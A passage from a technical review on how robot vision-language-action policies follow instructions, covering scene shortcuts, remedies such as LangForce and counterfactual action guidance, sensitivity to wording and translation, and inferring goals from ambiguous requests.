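Most robot recordings pair each scene with a single task, so a policy trained on them can usually infer the task from the scene without the instruction. Some remedies change the data, some change the training objective, and others amplify the instruction's effect while the robot is running.

### Recordings with more than one task per scene

Lian and colleagues recommend that people who collect robot data favour ambiguous scenes, where only the instruction determines the task. A few such recordings can make a large difference. In one experiment in *When Vision Overrides Language*, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two alternatives. They then instructed a real arm to do four of the alternative tasks, such as picking up the left cup instead of the middle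 one, ten times each. It succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two of each. Scene entropy across these three conditions was 0, 0.53 and 0.82 bits. The extra demonstrations also taught the arm the movements, so following the instructions better probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Counterfactual labels are meant to achieve the same effect without new recordings. *CAST* (2025), by Glossop, Chen and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to propose other instructions that the robot could have received in a recorded scene, along with matching actions. The new actions are necessary because relabelling a recording of a robot fetching the ketchup as "fetch the milk" would teach the policy the wrong meaning of "milk". The method therefore depends on the quality of the generated actions.

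Even with many tasks per scene, a policy can memorise one movement for each sentence, as several did on RoboFollow. Guo and colleagues tested whether changing π0.5's fine-tuning on the sixteen tasks of Scene 2 would prevent this. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised its intent scores by 4 to 6 points at every level, so the gap on new word combinations stayed about the same.

More varied wording helped somewhat. With five phrasings of each instruction instead of one, the intent score rose from 72.8% to 79.0% when the objects had moved, and from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the instruction were new. For new word combinations in the familiar layout, the score was 31.6% with one phrasing, 37.8% with three and 32.0% with five. Training for three times as many steps raised the score on trained instructions from 86.4% to 93.6%, but the score with moved objects fell from 79.2%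 to 75.7%. We would expect this if the policy was memorising positions, although the drop is small.

Adding demonstrations from other scenes didn't help with new combinations either. π0.5 scored 32.4% on them after training on all 3,750 RoboFollow demonstrations, and 37.8% after training on only the 800 from Scene 2.

Adding new arrangements of the same objects may be the most important change, but none of these experiments tried it. If "the block to the right of the red ball" refers to a different place in each recording, an agent can't fit the data by remembering one position. Guo and colleagues leave this test for future work because it needs new training layouts that don't overlap with the test layouts.

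### π0.7 and its longer prompts

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader approach from Physical Intelligence. The policy has about 5 billion parameters and learned mainly by imitation, from recordings of many kinds of robot and videos of people. The data included attempts by earlier policies, some of which had been trained with reinforcement learning.

Many of those attempts were slow or unsuccessful, and a policy that imitates failures would normally learn to fail. The researchers therefore added to the instruction in the prompt, which can contain the overall task, the current step, the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. When the robot runs, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. On a laundry-folding task, the policy kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings with these labels. Without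 the labels, the additional recordings could make it worse.

The labels mostly affect how well the robot moves. They help with instructions indirectly, by letting developers keep varied data they would otherwise throw away. In a controlled comparison, researchers removed either the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks or a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance on short, unfamiliar tasks much more.

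Subgoal images, another part of the prompt, act on the instruction more directly by showing how the scene should look once the current step is done. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates them from the current camera views and the step, such as "open the fridge door", and the policy receives them along with the words. The image model generates new ones whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

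Ai and colleagues tested instruction following in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each of the 14 scenarios required the robot to follow three to six instructions in sequence. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of them than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. All three models succeeded on simple requests, such as putting a spoon to the left of a fork. π0.7 did better on unusual ones, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate, and subgoal images improved its results further.

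In two tests, the robot had to do the opposite of what it had learned. In the recordings, clearing a table meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but the first test's instruction was to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. The second test's instruction was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings showed only the reverse. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on both tests, but it needed the subgoal images to succeed on the microwave task. For that task, the action network evidently couldn't get enough information from the words alone, so the image model had to turn them into a picture first.

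People could also talk π0.7 through longer tasks for which it had no robot demonstrations, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Earlier models did very poorly at this. When Ai and colleagues trained a planner on the spoken steps, the robot did about as well with the planner as it had with a person instructing it.

These results are the best evidence that broad training makes robots follow instructions more reliably. However, they come from the company that built the model, and π0.7 differs from π0.5 in its backbone, memory, data and prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each change. The results don't conflict with those from RoboFollow, because Ai and colleagues tested a broadly trained policy without fine-tuning it for each task, while Guo and colleagues fine-tuned policies on a few tasks in fixed layouts. Nobody has reported how π0.7 performs on RoboFollow,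 or how well it follows instructions after narrow fine-tuning.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

For data that already exists, Lian and colleagues propose a different training objective, which they call LangForce. It still trains the policy to imitate, but adds a reward for actions from which an observer could work out the instruction. With *v* for the image, ℓ for the instruction and *a* for the action, Bayes' rule gives

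log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side compares how likely the action is with and without the instruction. The right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once we have seen the action.

Suppose half the recordings in Ana's kitchen show the cup going to the sink and half show it going to the shelf. From the image alone, the chance of guessing the instruction correctly is 0.5. If the robot heads for the sink, we can be sure what the instruction was, and the log ratio is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If it makes the same movement for both instructions, the log ratio is zero.

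If every recording in the kitchen shows the sink, the instruction can be predicted from the image alone, so the ideal objective rewards no action. It therefore doesn't help in the scenes that cause the worst shortcuts. Lian and colleagues call ambiguous data the fundamental solution and present LangForce as a way to make better use of existing recordings.

Their network approximates the formula with 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, which are all that the action network receives from the backbone. In this backbone, each token can take in information only from earlier tokens. Queries placed before the instruction receive only the image, while queries placed after it receive both. Training uses both orders and minimises

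L = 0.7·L_image+text + 0.3·L_image − 0.1·L_ratio,

where the first two terms are errors in predicting the action. When deployed, the robot uses only the second order, so the method doesn't slow it down.

The ratio term departs from the theory. It rewards the image-only queries for helping the backbone predict the instruction, but those queries have access to neither the instruction nor the recorded action, so in principle they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the image. The method may work partly for another reason, such as preserving the backbone's language ability. Lian and colleagues found that their ordinary model could no longer hold a conversation after robot training, but the LangForce model could.

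The reported success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On SimplerEnv, adding the queries without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement there came from the objective. Neither benchmark changes the task while keeping the scene the same, so some of these gains could come from better movement or better vision.

A test on a real robot arm is more relevant because the demonstrations for four vegetables all came from the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the same model without it. When a block was in a colour absent from training, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the model without it and 7 for π0.5.

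### Exaggerating the difference the words make

A developer can also leave the policy as it is and change how the robot uses its output. Classifier-free guidance, which SIMA 1 used for its keystrokes, has a simple form for robot actions:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

Here a_cond is the action the policy predicts with the instruction, a_uncond is the action predicted without it, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1, the formula returns a_cond unchanged. SIMA 1's λ corresponds to ω − 1.

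*When Vision Overrides Language* applies this idea to vision shortcuts under the name Counterfactual Action Guidance. Suppose the ketchup that the robot always picks up is 10 cm to the left of the gripper (−10), and the milk is 10 cm to the right (+10). Without an instruction, the policy predicts a target of −10. When told to pick up the milk, it predicts −2, because the instruction affects it too little. Guidance with ω = 1.5 gives −10 + 1.5 × 8 = +2, which is on the milk's side but still short of it. With ω = 3 it gives +14, which overshoots the milk. If the robot is asked for the ketchup, both predictions are −10 and guidance changes nothing.

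The simplest way to get a_uncond is to give the policy a blank instruction. Because this can disrupt the policy, the researchers also trained a separate vision-only policy on the same recordings. The table shows how each version did on LIBERO-CF, which tests new tasks in familiar scenes. Each cell gives three percentages, for no guidance, guidance with a blank instruction, and guidance with the vision-only policy.

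| Policy | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |
| π0 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 / 19.5 / 17.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 31.1 |

Guidance reduced completion of the original task more than it increased completion of the requested one. With the vision-only policy, π0.5 completed the original task 24.7 points less often, but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. In the remaining cases it completed neither, as we might expect if exaggerated movements often end between two objects. OpenVLA-OFT barely responds to language, so it needed stronger guidance (ω = 3.0, compared with 1.5 for the others), and even then it almost never completed the requested task.

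On real robots, guidance with a vision-only policy raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The gain was largest when the instructions named different destinations for the same cup. Successes rose from 2 to 7 in ten attempts for "put the cup on the plate" and from 2 to 6 for "put the cup in the basket". Guidance helped much less when the robot had to choose among three identical cups. When the instruction specified the left cup, the arm went to the familiar middle one in 8 of ten attempts without guidance and 7 with it.

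Guidance also worked well in combination with extra demonstrations. On the four alternative tasks from the data experiment, guidance raised successes from 3 to 8 out of 40 with no demonstrations of the alternatives, from 8 to 20 with one of each, and from 22 to 30 with two of each. Guidance requires the robot to run two predictions for every movement, which increased the delay from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

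### The same remedies on RoboFollow

Guo and colleagues tried versions of these remedies on RoboFollow's Scene 2 and got much worse results. They also tried a stronger backbone, the newer vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B, which correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in the scene, compared with 3 for π0.5's fine-tuned backbone. They attached an action network to this model and trained it on the robot data, in some versions mixing in questions about images to preserve its understanding.

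The table gives intent scores in percent. L0 repeats the training conditions, L1 moves the objects, L2 combines familiar words in new ways, and L3 does both.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5, guidance at 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| π0.5, guidance at 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL policy | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
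| with general image questions | 60.1 | 3.5 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| with questions about Scene 2 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| with both kinds of question | 66.6 | 2.9 | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

The policy with the stronger backbone almost always failed when the objects moved. A model may be able to describe where the red cube is without using that information to control the arm. But the comparison with π0.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone, because π0.5 had also learned from a large amount of other robot data.

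Guo and colleagues describe LangForce's effect as marginal, but it did much worse than the ordinary Qwen3-VL policy. Its intent score was 18.6% rather than 31.1% at L2, and zero rather than 14.8% at L3. Even under training conditions, it completed 35.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6%. Guo and colleagues suggest that LangForce strengthens the statistical link between text and movement without teaching what the words mean. The formula supports this. In a scene with sixteen equally common tasks, a policy that has memorised sixteen sentences produces actions that identify the instruction perfectly, so it gets the full log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is also the most that a policy that understands the sentences could get.

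That explains why LangForce wouldn't help with new combinations, but not why it made the policy worse. Part of the reason may be that Lian and colleagues developed the method on far larger datasets than Scene 2's 800 demonstrations. Their vegetable test also used objects from training, so it provides little evidence about L1 to L3.

The two groups report opposite effects of guidance on the same model, π0.5. Guo and colleagues attribute the harm to a_uncond, the action predicted without the instruction. When the scene determines the task, a_uncond is a stable prediction of what the robot usually does, so the difference between it and the prediction made with the instruction reflects the words. In a scene with sixteen tasks, a policy without an instruction has to guess among them. The difference then depends largely on the guess, and amplifying that difference adds noise. Guo and colleagues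 observed erratic movements consistent with this explanation.

Even weak guidance can do harm. Suppose π0.5 correctly aims for a block at +10 cm when given the instruction, but without it would happen to aim for one at −10 cm. Guidance at 1.2 moves the target to −10 + 1.2 × 20 = +14 cm, so the gripper goes 4 cm past a block it would otherwise have reached. On LIBERO-CF, the policy usually responded too weakly to the instruction, so exaggerating the response moved it in the right direction, but on RoboFollow's trained instructions the policy was already responding strongly enough.

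How a policy learns to act without instructions could also matter. Developers usually prepare a model for classifier-free guidance by deleting the instruction from random training examples. In the Counterfactual Action Guidance experiments, a π0.5 model prepared this way touched the requested object in only 9.5% of trials on the tasks with background objects, even with guidance, while ordinary π0.5 without guidance touched it in 39.3%. If Guo and colleagues prepared their policy the same way, that could account for some of the damage.

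LIBERO-Goal would be a good place to separate these explanations because its ten tasks share one scene, but LIBERO-CF has no suite based on it. If the trouble comes from guessing among tasks, Counterfactual Action Guidance should lower π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal's trained instructions, even when the guidance uses the separately trained vision-only policy that worked best elsewhere.

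## What happens when the wording or the task is new?

Suppose Ana's robot has learned to "put the cup by the sink" and "put the plate on the shelf". "Leave the cup next to the sink" rephrases a task it knows. "Put the plate by the sink" combines words it knows in a new way. "Put the colander by the sink" contains a new word, and "wring out the sponge" also requires a movement the robot has never made. These kinds of novelty overlap, because a new phrasing often includes a new word, but policies perform very differently on them.

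### One changed word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) measured how much a single edit to an instruction can change a policy's success rate in simulation. They tested two VLAs trained by imitation. π0.5 turned on a stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% without the word "purple", even though its developers had fine-tuned it on several phrasings of each task.

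To find such cases, the researchers had a language model propose sets of phrases that differed by one edit but asked for the same thing. They tested each phrase 72 times on π0 and 50 times on π0.5, using the same arrangements of objects throughout. They kept a set if the gap between its best and worst phrases was statistically significant (p < 0.05) and, for π0.5, at least 18 points. They dropped sets in which the worst phrase could refer to more than one object, such as "bottle" when the table held two bottles. This left 26 sets for π0 and 15 for π0.5.

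They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and about 21 of the 426 pairs they tried on π0.5 would pass the significance test by chance. Luck can't explain a difference between 100% and 2%, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs passed. On other tasks only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce, so there is little evidence that single words mattered on those tasks. Convoluted rewording similarly lowered success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks but only from 52% to 48% on the others.

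Some edits had consistent effects. Saying "dish" instead of "plate" lowered π0's success by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. Specific names usually worked better than general ones; for example, "pepsi" beat "soda" by 39 points. But "pepsi" also beat "Pepsi" by 44 points, so the policy evidently reacts to spelling as well as meaning. "Purple" lowered success by 30 points on a different eggplant task. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5's predicted actions were more sensitive to changed verbs, and GR00T N1.7's to changed nouns.

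### Finding a better wording

Watts and Cui also asked how much a policy could gain from wording alone. If S_t(ℓ) is the success rate on task *t* with phrase ℓ, and ℓ_t is the benchmark's own instruction, the possible gain is

max_ℓ S_t(ℓ) − S_t(ℓ_t)

A vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings of each task in each of three rounds, guided by the scores from earlier rounds. The researchers then retested the winning phrasing, partly on arrangements the search hadn't used, so that a lucky score wouldn't count.

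π0 did 21 points better on tasks whose nouns all appeared in its training data than on tasks with unfamiliar nouns. With the best phrasing of each task, this gap shrank to 3 points, so the policy must have been able to make most of the necessary movements. For π0.5, the comparison was between tasks inside and outside its fine-tuning, and wording helped much less. The gap shrank only from 45 points (97% against 52%) to 33 (99% against 66%). A good phrase can apparently get a policy past an unfamiliar noun more easily than past an unfamiliar task.

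A user can't run dozens of trials before every request, so Watts and Cui looked for general rules for wording instructions. They scored 5,453 pairs of task and phrase. For tasks they could simulate, the score was the success rate over 36 attempts. For the rest, it was how far the predicted gripper movement was from a recorded demonstration, which is a rougher guide. The language model Claude then turned the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish" and changing "onto" to "on". When a new instruction arrives, a language model rewrites it once using the rules, and the unchanged policy receives the new version. This adds roughly 4 to 20 seconds before the robot moves.

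The rules were tested with π0 on 12 tasks that had not been used to create them. Some requests came from 37 people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask for it, and a model wrote the rest. The table shows results for the most successful type of rulebook, with ranges across three models that applied the rules.

| Requests | Success without rewriting | Relative gain from rewriting with rules | Relative gain over rewriting without rules |
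|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 23.0% | 20–25% | 6–11% |
| Written by a model, natural | 26.0% | 16–21% | 5–7% |
| Written by a model, convoluted | 24.5% | 24–27% | 23–29% |

The relative gains of 16% to 27% amount to 4 to 6.5 percentage points, so the robot still failed about seven times in ten. On natural requests, a good part of the gain came from having a capable model rewrite the sentence, even without the rules. The rules mattered most for convoluted requests, where rewriting without them didn't help. When a model reworded the benchmark's own instructions without the rules, success fell from 36.1% to 30.5%, although there was only one instruction per task.

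With π0.5 on LIBERO, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten tasks the model had been fine-tuned on, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. They made no difference on ten tasks it had not been fine-tuned on. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the roughly nine requests that used those words. If all of those requests came from the fine-tuned tasks, this one substitution would account for about 4 points of the 4.2-point improvement.

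### Why benchmarks disagree about wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite LIBERO's instructions to be longer and more conversational, to describe objects indirectly, or to require more reasoning. The rewrites lowered ten policies' scores by 14 to 50 points. The researchers still call the policies largely insensitive to language, because changes such as moving the camera usually lowered scores more.

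Two later studies kept closer to the original instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases meant to preserve every reference to an object, and contrasted its results with those of LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that also varies object names. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos, 2026) tested a policy built on Nvidia's Cosmos3 model, first changing only the syntax and then replacing the names of objects or surfaces in seven of ten instructions.

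| Policy | Tasks | Change in wording | Points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | all four LIBERO suites | longer or less direct | 49.7 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | all four LIBERO suites | longer or less direct | 15.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | paraphrase, same objects | 38.0 | Li and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-Goal | paraphrase, same objects | 10.4 | Li and colleagues |
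| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-Goal | paraphrase, including object names | about 33 | LIBERO-Para |
| π0.5 | fine-tuned LIBERO tasks | convoluted | 50 | Watts and Cui |
| Cosmos3 policy | LIBERO-Goal | syntax only | 3.9 | Kirouane and colleagues |
| Cosmos3 policy | LIBERO-Goal | synonyms such as "hob" for "stove" | 4.7 | Kirouane and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much each policy relies on the instruction. Li and colleagues measured this by giving a policy the instruction for another task in the same scene and checking how much its success on the original task fell. Across three policies and four suites, paraphrases lowered success only where swapping the instruction had lowered it a lot. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, this happened only on the Goal suite, so an average over all four suites hides most of these two policies' sensitivity to wording.

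Fei and colleagues went further, concluding that these models tend to ignore language completely. They reported that leaving the instruction blank seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite. *Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse, with a loss of 8.5 points on Long and 89 on Goal. The later result makes more sense, because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

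Li and colleagues report that LIBERO-Para attributes most of its performance losses to changed names for objects. New names don't always cause trouble, since the Cosmos3 policy handled "hob" well. Its developers kept its language model frozen during robot training, which may have preserved the model's knowledge of synonyms. One of Li's co-authors judged that 32% of their paraphrases accidentally changed the task, but the losses were similar on the rest.

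Newer scores on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions are higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2%, seven points below the same policy's score on the original benchmark. But a good LIBERO-Plus score doesn't guarantee a good score on other tests of paraphrased instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the policy with the best overall LIBERO-Plus average ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para, where success ranged from 51% to 82%.

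Combining several paraphrases while the robot runs doesn't help much. Li and colleagues write the action predicted from paraphrase *k* as

A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k,

where a* is a correct action, b_k is the error caused by that wording and ε_k is random noise. Averaging cancels the noise, but not an error that all the paraphrases share. OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time on Spatial with its training instruction and 47.6% with one paraphrase. When the robot had three paraphrases and took the action closest to the other two, it succeeded 53.2% of the time, which could be chance.

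Extra training on paraphrased instructions worked much better. After about an hour of it, OpenVLA no longer lost performance when Li and colleagues reworded a request, even in phrasings held out of training. The same amount of training on the original wording left a loss of 32 points. The policy still depended on its instruction, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring language. π0's large swings show that this training does not always solve the problem completely.

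### Known words in new combinations

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) provides the classic evidence on new combinations of familiar verbs and objects. Its agents started with no knowledge of language and learned from reward. In a simulated 3D room, one agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift one of the others, it succeeded almost every time. Another agent learned to lift every object and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time. Lifting transferred easily because it barely depended on an object's shape in this simulator.

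The researchers then tested whether the agent's surroundings affected this ability. They built the putting task in both the 3D room and a flat grid seen from above, and let the agents practise putting only three objects. Both agents reached 99% success in training. With seven other objects, the agent in the room succeeded 63% of the time and the agent in the grid 40%. When the grid agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around itself, its success rose to 60%. In this view the agent always appears in the same place, so a movement looks the same wherever it happens. Hiding part of the grid alone didn't produce the same improvement.

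Seeing objects from many angles also helped. Hill and colleagues trained a network to pick out objects by colour and shape from a single still image, and it was right 80% of the time on new combinations. An agent that had nearly the same network but could move towards the objects was right every time.

Negation was harder. With two objects in the room, an agent that had practised "not" with six words chose correctly only 40% of the time when "not" came with another word, which is worse than guessing. Practising with 40 words raised this to 60%, and practising with 100 raised it to 78%.

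Later work, such as the experiment on π0.7's training data, also suggests that variety matters. But π0.5's low scores on RoboFollow's recombined instructions show that familiar words don't guarantee success. One likely reason for the difference is that Hill's agents encountered the objects in new positions in every episode, while each RoboFollow training scene had a fixed layout.

Robot experiments provide less support for the effect of a first-person view. In LIBERO-Plus, when the external camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with an additional camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8% without it. However, the researchers moved only the external camera, so the wrist camera may have helped only because its position on the wrist didn't change. They didn't test new combinations of words.

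### New words and new movements

RT-2 showed in 2023 that a robot could act on a name that appeared only in its internet training data. Instructions in foreign languages test this transfer more systematically, because the scene and the movements stay the same while the words do not appear in the robot data.

Chen and colleagues translated LIBERO's instructions into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. π0.5 lost 78 to 88.5 points on LIBERO-Goal, depending on the language, about as much as it lost with no instruction (85). A policy built on Qwen3-VL, a multilingual model, scored 97.5% in English and 95.5% in Chinese, although its robot training included no Chinese. But it scored only 10.5% in French.

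A backbone can therefore be multilingual without the policy being able to use all its languages. Chen and colleagues found that a related policy represented Chinese instructions much like their English equivalents, while those in the other three languages lay further away. They trained a new version on translated questions about images as well as on the robot data, and added a penalty for each translated question:

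penalty = λ · (1 − cos(Uᵀh_translated, Uᵀh_English))

Here *h* is the model's internal vector for a question, U picks out the directions in which these vectors vary most, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the vectors for the two versions point the same way within those directions. The success rate on Goal rose to 77.5% in French and stayed at 97.0% in English.

Kirouane and colleagues got worse results with Greek. Their policy also had a Qwen3-VL language model, but after training on English instructions alone it followed Greek ones only 9% of the time, close to chance. After training in both languages, it scored 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The researchers conclude that a policy needs demonstrations labelled in the new language, but Chen's results for Chinese, and for French after the extra training, suggest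 that this isn't always true. The bilingual policy also scored 23.3 points lower on average when given an independent Greek translation of the same ten instructions.

Pretraining also helps with some new English nouns. "Pepsi" never appeared in the robot data for Watts and Cui's π0, yet in lower case it worked better than "soda". Adding a colour often helped with unfamiliar nouns. For example, adding "black" to "keyboard" improved the result by 42 points. It could hurt with familiar nouns, as when adding "yellow" to "plate" lowered the result by 22 points. A known colour may help the policy find an object whose name it only partly recognises.

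Understanding a word doesn't enable a policy to perform the movement it describes, as the unmodified Gemini models' poor results in SIMA 2's games showed. When people verbally guided π0.7 through loading an air fryer, their instructions split the task into movements closer to those in its training. SIMA 2's success in games it hadn't trained on also relied on training with similar controls and actions.

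### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

A robot that fails because Ana says "hot plate" seems to pay too much attention to words. A robot that fetches the ketchup when she asks for milk seems to pay too little. The same policy can do both if it chooses among tasks it already knows, using the scene and the resemblance of the sentence to its training instructions. As a simplified model, suppose it picks the task *t* with the highest score:

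score(t) = ln p(t | scene) + 5 · similarity(instruction, training instruction for t)

Suppose ten tasks are equally common in Ana's kitchen, so only similarity matters. "Switch on the stove" has a similarity of 0.9 to "turn on the stove" and 0.4 to "put the bowl on the plate", so the robot turns on the stove. Changing "stove" to "hot plate" in Ana's instruction changes those similarities to 0.6 and 0.7, so the robot puts the bowl on the plate instead.

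Suppose that 99% of the recordings in another scene show the ketchup and 1% show the milk. Ana asks for the milk in the exact words used in training, which gives the milk a similarity of 1.0 and the ketchup 0.8. The milk scores −4.6 + 5.0 = 0.4, and the ketchup scores about 0 + 4.0 = 4.0. The robot therefore fetches the ketchup, and it would still do so if Ana used a synonym for "milk".

A policy that fails at the task it was given sometimes does a different one. Kirouane and colleagues checked which of Goal's ten tasks one bilingual policy had completed by the end of each episode. It had completed a different task in 82% of its failures in Greek and in none of its failures in English. When told in Greek to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, it succeeded in 94% of attempts, but it never succeeded when told to put the wine bottle there, and sometimes moved the bowl instead. In an example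 from Chen and colleagues, a policy told in French to turn on the stove went for the bowl and plate.

The model leaves out the fact that unfamiliar wording can also disrupt the movement itself. OpenVLA lost 38 points to paraphrases on Spatial, even though the scene there already identifies the task. Rewriting a request in familiar words can help when the wording disrupts movement or resembles the wrong training instruction, but not when the scene outweighs even the exact training instruction.

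## What does an agent do with an ambiguous or impossible instruction?

An instruction can be ambiguous even when the agent knows every word in it. If there are two cups in the kitchen, "put the cup by the sink" doesn't determine which one Ana's robot should move. Other requests are unclear about the place ("next to the green bowl" could mean any side of it), the quantity ("a few blocks") or whose preferences count. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested robots on ambiguities like these and on ambiguous pronouns, as when a user mentions an apple and a bottle of water, adds that "it is rotten", and asks the robot to dispose of it.

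A robot can respond to an ambiguous instruction by guessing, inferring what the user means from context, or asking. Guessing is fine when the user has no preference. If Ana asks for a soda and would be happy with Coke or Sprite, asking her which one would waste her time. But if she asks for a cup and wants a particular one of two, a random guess will be wrong half the time.

### Inferring the goal from words and actions

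People often make an ambiguous request clear by what they are doing when they make it. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(words, actions | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely each goal was before Ana spoke or acted. P(words, actions | goal) is how likely Ana would be to speak and act as she did if she had that goal. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

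Suppose there is a used cup on Ana's table and a clean one on the shelf. She says "put the cup by the sink" while running hot water into the sink. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| | Used cup | Clean cup |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that she would use these words | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that she would be running hot water | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.01 |
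| Probability afterwards | 92% | 8% |

Based on her words alone, the probability that she wants the used cup is 67%, and the hot water raises it to 92%. Multiplying the two chances assumes that her words and actions are independent once we know which cup she wants.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built on this principle. Its only trained component is a pretrained language model, and it learned nothing from demonstrations or reward. For each possible goal, a planner works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together. CLIPS assumes that the person roughly follows this joint plan, and that an instruction is a short summary of a few important steps in it. The language model estimates how likely a person would be to express those steps in the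 instruction's words. CLIPS then updates the probability of each goal and takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

The assistant shouldn't count its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far, it may conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore infers the goal only from what the person says and does.

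The researchers tested it on 30 puzzles in a grid world and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. In the puzzles, a person wants one of four gems, which often lie behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", so the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

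The comparison included versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the actions, and a "literal" assistant that interpreted the instruction without considering the person's goal. For the puzzles, the researchers also tested 100 people and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Precision here is the share of the chosen forms of help that were correct.

| Method | Puzzles: probability given to true goal | Puzzles: precision | Household: probability given to true goal | Household: precision |
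|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal (more precise version) | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

With four gems, an assistant that ignored all the evidence would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. The actions alone barely improved on this in the puzzles, but they helped considerably when combined with the words. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both, while the literal assistants don't. CLIPS can also help without determining which gem the person wants. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

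These results show that combining the evidence helps under favourable conditions. CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of each world instead of camera images, and it could consider every possible goal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge would be impractical with many more goals. Its plans were also shorter than those of the other methods, but the researchers measured this with a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. Real people may be less predictable. GPT-4V's poor score is also weak evidence of how today's general models would perform.

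CLIPS can't ask a question, although the researchers suggest this as a next step. If the most likely goal has probability *p*, acting on a wrong guess costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs *c*, then asking is better when

(1 − p) · L > c

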